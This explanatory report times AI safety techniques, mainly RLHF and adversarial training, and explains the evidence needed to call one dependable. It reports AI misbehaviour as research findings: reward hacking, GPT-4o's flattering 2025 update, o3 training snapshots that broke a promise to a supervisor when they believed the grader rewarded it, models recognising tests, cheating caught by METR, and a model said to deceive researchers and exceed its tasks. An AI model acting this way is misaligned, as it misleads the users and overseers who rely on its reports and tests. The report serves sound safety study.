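# How long AI safety techniques take to go from demonstration to dependable use

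## What is being timed, and when does a safety technique count as dependable?

An AI safety technique is a method for making harmful or unwanted behaviour by an AI system rarer or easier to catch. Researchers usually present a technique first as an experiment on one or a few models. Some techniques then go into products that millions of people use, and fewer become something that a company, a regulator or a user can count on. The time these steps take matters for planning. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, safeguards differ widely in the time and resources they need, and some organisations already use risk forecasts to schedule the work.

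### Where a safety technique can act

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until the network is good at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In a second round, called post-training, the developer uses example answers and ratings of answers to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The developer then serves the model, which means running it for users on the developer's own computers. For each message, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce a reply one token at a time.

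Developers can apply safety techniques at any of these points. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, or reward refusals during post-training. While the model runs, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) can check for signs of a harmful request. Separate classifiers can screen the user's message and the reply. A text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices, lets anyone with the key check whether the model wrote a passage, even after the text has left the product.

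The stage at which a technique is applied affects how well it survives later changes to the model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model. Training a model further on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo its post-training.

### Demonstration, first production use and dependable use

A demonstration is the first public result showing that a technique works on a real model, under conditions the researchers chose. The paper or preprint usually gives its exact date. First production use is when the technique starts running in a product that serves ordinary users. Release notes, product documentation and system cards (the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models) are the evidence for this date, but they often give only the latest it could be. For example, if a system card from May describes a working classifier,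 the classifier was running by May but may have been running since January.

Dependable use is a stricter standard. Someone must have measured the technique's error rates on real traffic, the rates must stay within a stated bound as models and users change, and they must be low enough for others to rely on the technique. How low depends on the purpose. A filter that misses one insult in fifty may be good enough for a discussion forum, but a filter that misses one in fifty requests for help with a pathogen would be alarming.

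Wide use is no substitute for this evidence. Doctors gave lidocaine preventively to heart attack patients for 25 years with no evidence that it worked, according to *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of delays in medical research (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011).

Evidence about AI systems is scarce. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine public safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Privacy is part of the reason, because developers usually cannot share real conversations with outsiders, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment research blog. The most informative evidence therefore often stays with the company that built the model.

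Such evidence can exist, however. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the production data, then applied the same measurements to real ChatGPT conversations. A published record of this kind for a safety technique, repeated over several models, would be good grounds for saying when the technique became dependable.

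### How the choice of dates changes the lag

Researchers have timed progress in medicine for longer than in AI safety, and the results depend heavily on the start and end points chosen. Morris and colleagues found 23 papers that quantified the delay between research and patient benefit, but few were comparable because they covered different parts of the process. Three separate estimates all came to 17 years, even though they measured different things.

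Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to fix this problem by choosing 11 kinds of event that leave a clear date, and they separated first routine use in patients from adoption as standard practice. Even so, one of their cases can be timed in two ways. After the first evidence linking smoking to ill health, Britain took 26 years to ban tobacco advertising on television and 54 years to ban it more widely. The choice of starting point is just as open. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a post-training method, could plausibly be dated from work on games and simulated robots or from later work on language models.

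Publication can also lag behind the event it describes. In the history of the antipsychotic drug olanzapine, Hanney and colleagues found that the paper on the mid-stage trial appeared only after the late-stage trials had begun, and they had to date the animal tests from a later patent case. The same happens at AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep methods private. When OpenAI announced its forecasting method in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), on 16 June, it had already begun using the method in its safety reviews. The paper by Williams and colleagues dates from July. A lag counted from the paper would be negative, although the work behind it took time. Very short lags between demonstration and production are therefore somewhat suspect, because the actual demonstration may have taken place inside the company a year or more earlier.

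### Techniques that have not arrived

A list of the safety techniques now running in products includes only successes. Lags calculated from it will look short because it leaves out both the techniques that failed and the slow ones that have not reached products yet.

*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) shows the size of the first effect. It followed 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 whose authors had clearly promised a new treatment or preventive measure. By October 2002, 27 of the findings had led to a published randomised trial and five to a licensed use. Only one was in wide clinical use, according to the later review *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*. A study that traced only the five licensed treatments backwards would have found lags of less than 24 years and missed the other 96 findings.

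Statisticians call those 96 cases censored because the wait so far gives only a minimum for the lag. Some censored cases reach the endpoint later, and others never do. In the 2003 study, a finding that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later.

Leaving out slow cases causes a subtler error, which epidemiologists call right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) describes a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. A patient whose symptoms began on 31 March could enter that sample only by dying within days, so the sample makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it was. The correction can be large. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park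 and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of COVID-19's incubation period that rises from 3.49 days to 4.69 once the analysts allow for the missing slow cases.

In AI, too, a technique demonstrated in January 2025 can appear on a December 2026 list of techniques in production only if it took less than two years to get there. Because such a list leaves out slower techniques, a study should follow techniques forward from their demonstrations, and any pooled estimate of the wait has to include those that have not yet reached production.

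### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose a team runs 300 independent tests of a safeguard and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean tests is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* clean tests, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons when some were claiming series of operations without a death.

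A product with a million uses a day could satisfy the 1% bound and still fail 10,000 times daily. The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish it. If the true rate were 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day, all 300 tests would still pass about 74% of the time. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that typical test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day.

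Better use of a small test helps somewhat. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would produce a harmful answer to each query, whereas an ordinary test only records whether it did so once. They then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries. From 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. This method eases the problem of scale, but like the rule of three, it assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use and that nobody is adapting to the defence.

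Tests are often not independent, because test writers produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles the first variant will probably handle the rest. Under the standard correction, which Kaur gives, 25 variants per template with a correlation of only 0.1 between their outcomes reduce the effective number of tests to about 29% of the actual number. The 300 tests then carry roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

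### When use differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to build and test a technique and the inputs it receives in use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. By a standard measure of shared wording, the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Without a further argument connecting the test prompts to real queries, a clean result on the prompts gives no upper bound on failures in ordinary use. Because the chats were mostly ordinary, the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

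Testing on real traffic narrows the gap but does not close it. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Across three releases, their forecasts followed the real rates closely, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model worked about as well. Their worst error was for cases where the model used the browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. Differences between the test set-up and the live system caused most of the largest errors, more than changes in what users asked.

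A model may also recognise the test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each conventional test suite as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute caution in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that if models act on such recognition, test results may no longer be a guide to how they behave in deployment. The ability to recognise a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one, but it means evaluators cannot simply assume that a model is unaware of being tested.

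For detectors, the most damaging shift is often a change in the base rate, which is the proportion of examined items that contain what the detector is looking for. Suppose a classifier has a false positive rate of 1% (it wrongly flags one harmless request in 100) and a false negative rate of 5% (it misses one harmful request in 20). On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, it raises 480 alarms, of which 475 are correct. If it then screens a million requests of which 100 are harmful, it catches 95 of those but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. A company that blocked accounts based on these alarms would mostly be blocking innocent people, even though neither error rate has changed.

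The other assumption fails whenever someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. If the safeguard fails 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, does better, because they can learn from each refusal what to try next, and can reuse or share a prompt that works once. The failure rate on randomly drawn inputs is therefore a poor guide to an adaptive attacker's chances.

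Red teaming, an organised attempt to break a system, is a better guide, but it yields fewer data points than it seems to. Kaur counts 100 probes by one expert as a single trial if each probe depends on the answer to the last. Attackers also keep learning after the test ends. The Frontier Model Forum says one reason to keep monitoring safeguards in use is that they become less effective as people find new ways around them.

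### The measuring rule

Timing a safety technique requires the dates of its demonstration, first production use and dependable use, with the evidence for each. If the technique is not yet dependable, the record must say so. If two starting dates are defensible, the record gives the lag from each. If a document shows only that production use began by a certain date, the lag to that date is a maximum. A technique first demonstrated in December 2020 and still not dependable in December 2026 has a lag of at least six years, and the record must keep the words "at least". If only the developer holds the traffic data, the correct entry for dependable use is "not shown", which is a weaker verdict than "shown to fail". A technique can also stop being dependable if a new model or attack pushes its error rates past the stated bound, so the date of dependable use needs a note of the models and period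 that the measurements cover.

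## How long did reinforcement learning from human feedback take, and is it dependable now?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which output a person would pick. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

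Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew out of a safety concern. A system trained on a hand-written goal often satisfies the goal as written but not as intended, and learning the goal from people seemed like a way to prevent this.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried the idea on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true score from the learning system. Instead, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. After 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari games were harder. After 5,500 choices, the system had learned a good deal on most of them, but in Qbert it never got past the first level.

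In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time, a behaviour that had no ready-made score. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

Similar methods already existed for much smaller problems. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of work from 2012, which dealt with tasks that had four degrees of freedom. They made the approach more economical. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

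The paper also reported that the reward model captured only part of the goal when the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. OpenAI's blog post on the work described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it.

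### How a choice becomes a reward

The reward model gives each clip a total score. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

*P* = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work similarly. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing.

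Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made more probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

loss = −[μ ln *P* + (1 − μ) ln(1 − *P*)],

where ln is the natural logarithm and μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and ½ if they called it a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. Then *P*, the predicted chance that the person chooses A, is 0.69. If they choose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If they choose B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training pushes the two scores together. Adjusting the scores directly by half the gradient lowers A to about 0.86 and raises B to about 0.74. The predicted chance of choosing B rises from 31% to 47%, and the loss falls to 0.75.

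People also misclick, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95% and stops a single mistake from dominating the training.

### Moving to language

In 2017 there was no general-purpose language model to train with RLHF. GPT-2 came out in 2019, and that year Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied RLHF to its 774-million-parameter version in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People now chose the best of four passages of text. With 5,000 of these choices, the model learned to continue stories more cheerfully or more vividly, and raters preferred its text to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively.

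Language needed one important addition. A model that pursues the reward model's score without restraint soon produces gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln[π(*y*|*x*) / ρ(*y*|*x*)].

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score. The new model, which is the one in training, gives that answer with probability π(*y*|*x*), and the original model gives it with probability ρ(*y*|*x*). The strength of the penalty is set by β. Averaged over the new model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original. For example, if β is 0.1 and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to give an answer that scores 2.0, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, and the modified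 reward is about 1.7.

The formula has an exact best solution, in which the new model's probability for each answer is proportional to ρ(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β). Under this solution, a small error in the reward model can matter a lot. Suppose people like two answers equally and the original model gives them equally often, but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.8 higher. With β at 1, the new model would pick the higher-scored answer 69% of the time. With β at 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it would pick that answer more than 99.9% of the time. Real training moves the model toward this solution but stops short of it.

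When trained to summarise, the model learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. After 60,000 human choices, it mostly copied, and on news articles 98% of its sentences came straight from the source. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit posts. Copying is a safe way to be accurate, and the instructions did not tell raters to penalise it. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some raters were checking for copied text because that was quick.

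In a more alarming case, a bug in a code change reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while keeping its text fluent. Raters had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that lets a Toyota worker stop the assembly line.

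### Better labels, then a general assistant

The next step was mainly to improve the human data. Ziegler and colleagues had collected choices continuously while the model trained, which made careless raters hard to catch. Even the researchers agreed on the best of four answers only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected choices in batches, kept in close touch with the raters and released about 65,000 comparisons. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate such summaries.

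OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and published the paper, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, in March. InstructGPT extended RLHF from a single task to whatever customers asked for. Its training had three steps, which Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, still treats as canonical. First, the model learned to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts, and these rankings were used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, it made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when the researchers explicitly asked for toxic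 text, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free public website on 30 November 2022. To add conversation, trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant.

The date of first production use depends on how strictly the technique is defined. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it said that customers had been testing such models for more than a year and that they were now its default. But its later index of models lists those early versions as trained by supervised learning, to imitate human-written answers and model answers that raters had given the top score. The first model in the index trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning is text-davinci-003, which came out in the same week as ChatGPT. Under that stricter definition, production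 use came five years and five months after the demonstration on robots and Atari games, and three years and two months after the first work on language.

Part of the longer wait was for a language model good enough to be worth steering, which was separate from the method itself. Researchers spent the rest of the time controlling drift, improving the labels and widening the range of tasks.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

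A reward model stands in for human judgement. Training favours answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with six billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each of these, and scored the results with the large model. As optimisation continued, the small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell.

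For reinforcement learning, the gain in the true score fitted a simple curve:

gain = *d*(α − β′ ln *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β′ are constants fitted to each reward model. (β′ has nothing to do with the penalty strength β.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln *d* = α/β′ − 1. The gain vanishes entirely at ln *d* = α/β′, which is about 2.7 times as far out in *d*, or 7.4 times in KL divergence. If the curve holds that far, a developer who keeps pushing ends up with a model no better than the one they started from.

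The true score peaked higher with larger reward models and more comparisons. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model.

The experiment included a true score, but a developer training a commercial model has only substitutes, such as more raters, other tests and users' reactions, and each of these can also miss problems.

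### The flattering update of April 2025

By 2025 OpenAI was combining many reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answer. In late April of that year it updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened with unusual frankness.

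The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually marks a real failure, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it flattered them. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and released the update.

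The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Monitoring caught the fault within days, but the training method had produced it and every formal check between training and release had missed it. OpenAI gave no figure for how often the model flattered people before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rate changed. Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when they are hard to quantify.

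### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

With GPT-4o, the problem was that the signals rewarded the wrong things. A different problem arises if a model learns to work out what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of what its developer or user wants. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model looks exactly like a well-behaved one.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model cares more about its grader's preferences or its developer's. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the developer preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy follows the preference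 its documents gave the grader, the model cares more about the grader.

The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this test to four snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Results changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later snapshots probably weren't just more responsive to documents of any kind.

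They then applied the test to honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot could look more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. A task about falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

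The evidence comes from only one run, which had no safety training, so it does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short, and the run focused on capabilities. The grader in the invented documents was an automatic code checker, not a reward model trained on human choices, so the result bears on reinforcement learning in general, of which RLHF is one form. Still, RLHF also uses a grader, and Højmark and colleagues argue that ordinary training cannot easily remove the habit, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks.

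*Physics of RL*, a post with a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking, the habit of asking what the grader will check, more likely to spread. If a run contains 1,000 kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind earns reward in a thousandth of the run, while reward-seeking can earn reward throughout. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

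In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues gave a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework explains changes in how common a trait is by separating the training pressures behind them, which researchers can measure. They checked it on real training runs, and it too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training environments favour strategies that work across many settings. This matters because variety is growing. Lambert puts current large runs at around a million training environments and says that reinforcement learning now uses more computing, on balance, than the initial training on text.

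### A good product method, an unproven safety method

RLHF became useful in about five years because a product method has to improve the typical answer, and human comparisons of answers are good for that. A safety method also has to control rare, serious failures, and comparisons provide little information about those. If one prompt in 100,000 leads to serious harm, a random sample of 33,000 prompts, the number used to train InstructGPT's reward model, would contain an average of 0.33 such prompts. Developers can deliberately add dangerous prompts, but they have to guess which ones matter.

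In the method's defence, it has kept improving. Developers no longer rely on one reward model and one round of training. Lambert describes many rounds, with AI judges doing some of the scoring, and Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback with a model's judgements based on written principles. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models directly on traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, to test whether good behaviour spreads to situations outside the training.

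Some evidence from 2026 also suggests stability. Assuming no change in misbehaviour rates predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the simulation by Williams and colleagues did. Dependability requires, in part, that rates hold steady through an upgrade, but steady rates don't show that misbehaviour is becoming less common.

Newer models have not been better in every respect either. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, a research group that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1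 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September.

The public reports do not identify which part of the training was at fault, and OpenAI may have raised its standard between the two models. The decision supports one part of the defenders' reply. In April 2025 OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts about a model's behaviour, and 17 months later it gave up a planned release over similar concerns. But this was an improvement in checking models rather than in training them. If the training were dependable, a developer could expect the next model to behave at least as well as the last, but OpenAI found out that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the standard only by testing it.

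No developer has published error rates for RLHF on real traffic that stayed within a stated bound over several models. This report therefore lists dependable use of RLHF as "not shown", and the lag from the 2017 demonstration is at least nine and a half years.

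## Why has adversarial training not produced dependable robustness after more than a decade?

RLHF mainly improves a model's typical answer. Researchers developed adversarial training for failures that somebody causes on purpose. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "ship". Researchers can state exactly how an attacker may change a picture and count how often the attack succeeds.

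### Small changes that add up

In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image networks fail with changes that people could hardly see. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading network of the time, classified correctly, and altered each one until the network labelled it an ostrich. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

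Random changes to an image do far less harm than tailored changes of the same size. In one experiment, a network still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after heavy random noise had made them hard to read. Tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the images with tailored changes also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

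A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change every number by up to ε does the most damage by shifting each one in the harmful direction, which moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of inputs.

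Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. In CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour pictures in ten categories, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and an attacker may usually change each number by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker can therefore move a linear classifier's score by about 96 times the average size of its weights. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about twice that average.

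Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly because designers choose components that are easy to train. Theorists are still studying why vulnerability to adversarial examples is so common, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### Training against the worst case

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network, which improved its ordinary accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues measured resistance to attack and found that their network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered to fool it after normal training, but 17.9% after adversarial training. Training on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, and the error rate stayed at 86% or more.

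They used the same quick, one-step method to create the attacks for training and for this test, however. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks had no resistance to a search that took several steps. They proposed training against the worst change that a strong search could find:

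min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. The attacker adds a change δ from the allowed set *S*, which on CIFAR-10 means changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. *L* is the loss, which is high when the network gives the wrong answer, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker picks δ to maximize the loss, and the developer picks θ to minimize that worst-case loss.

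The training loop has five steps:

1. Take a batch of pictures with their correct labels.
2. Move each picture to a random point within the allowed range.
3. Shift every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any number that has left the range. Mądry and colleagues did this seven times for each CIFAR-10 picture.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
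5. Repeat with the next batch, so that the attacks always target the current network.

Suppose a classifier with two inputs computes the score 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂, where a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". A cat picture with *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.6 scores 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so the classifier correctly answers "cat". An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 lowers the score most by reducing *x*₁ to 0.4 and raising *x*₂ to 0.7. The score then falls by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, to −0.2, and the classifier answers "dog".

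The usual loss for a cat picture is ln(1 + e^(−score)), so the attack raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.80. The altered picture scores −0.2, so the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.55. A training step of size 1 therefore adds 0.55 times the altered picture to the weights, which become 3.22 and −1.62. The original picture now scores 0.64. An attack can lower this score by at most 0.1 × (3.22 + 1.62) = 0.48, to 0.16, so the classifier answers "cat" even in the worst case. The worst-case loss has fallen from 0.80 to 0.62.

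This calculation finds the worst change exactly for a linear classifier, but with a deep network the developer has to search for it. A failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists.

### From 46% to 75%

With ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, and the network got 45.8% right under the team's strongest attack. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, their network got 89.3% right under attack. They concluded that "adversarially robust deep learning models may be within current reach".

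Researchers now compare such networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). The best CIFAR-10 entry gets 75.28% of pictures right under attack and 93.6% without one. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made: they took an adversarially trained network that scored 73.71% under attack and filtered out small variations in its internal signals. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found that the newest model on it still dated from 2024.

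From June 2017 to June 2024, the best result rose by 29.5 percentage points, or about 4.2 points a year. No new record was set in the two years to July 2026, which lowers the average to about 3.2 points a year. The true gain is probably slightly larger, because the 2017 figure comes from Mądry and colleagues' own attack, which is usually easier to withstand than AutoAttack.

Even the record-holding model is far from dependable, because an attacker can make it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it normally classifies correctly.

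### The price in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at its normal job. Some faint patterns in a picture help to identify an object, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. A robust network has to rely on them less, and so loses useful information. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. These are the figures for the most robust network on each benchmark:

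| Benchmark | Allowed change | Robust network, under attack | Robust network, no attack | Best ordinary network, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Part of the gap between the last two columns reflects differences in network design. When Bunzel compared only networks with the same architecture, the robust ones were still, on average, between 4 and 14 points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the benchmark and the type of attack. This loss of accuracy has shrunk since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' robust network got 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. The current record holder gets 93.6% right.

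Whether a product benefits from a robust network depends on how often it is attacked. Suppose a company can choose between the two CIFAR-10 networks in the table, and the ordinary one always fails under attack. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust network is the better choice only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a mistake on an attacked input is 100 times as bad as other mistakes, the threshold falls to about 0.08%. A company that sorts holiday photographs would probably choose the ordinary network, while one that screens for malicious files might choose the robust one.

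### Data, computing and a ceiling

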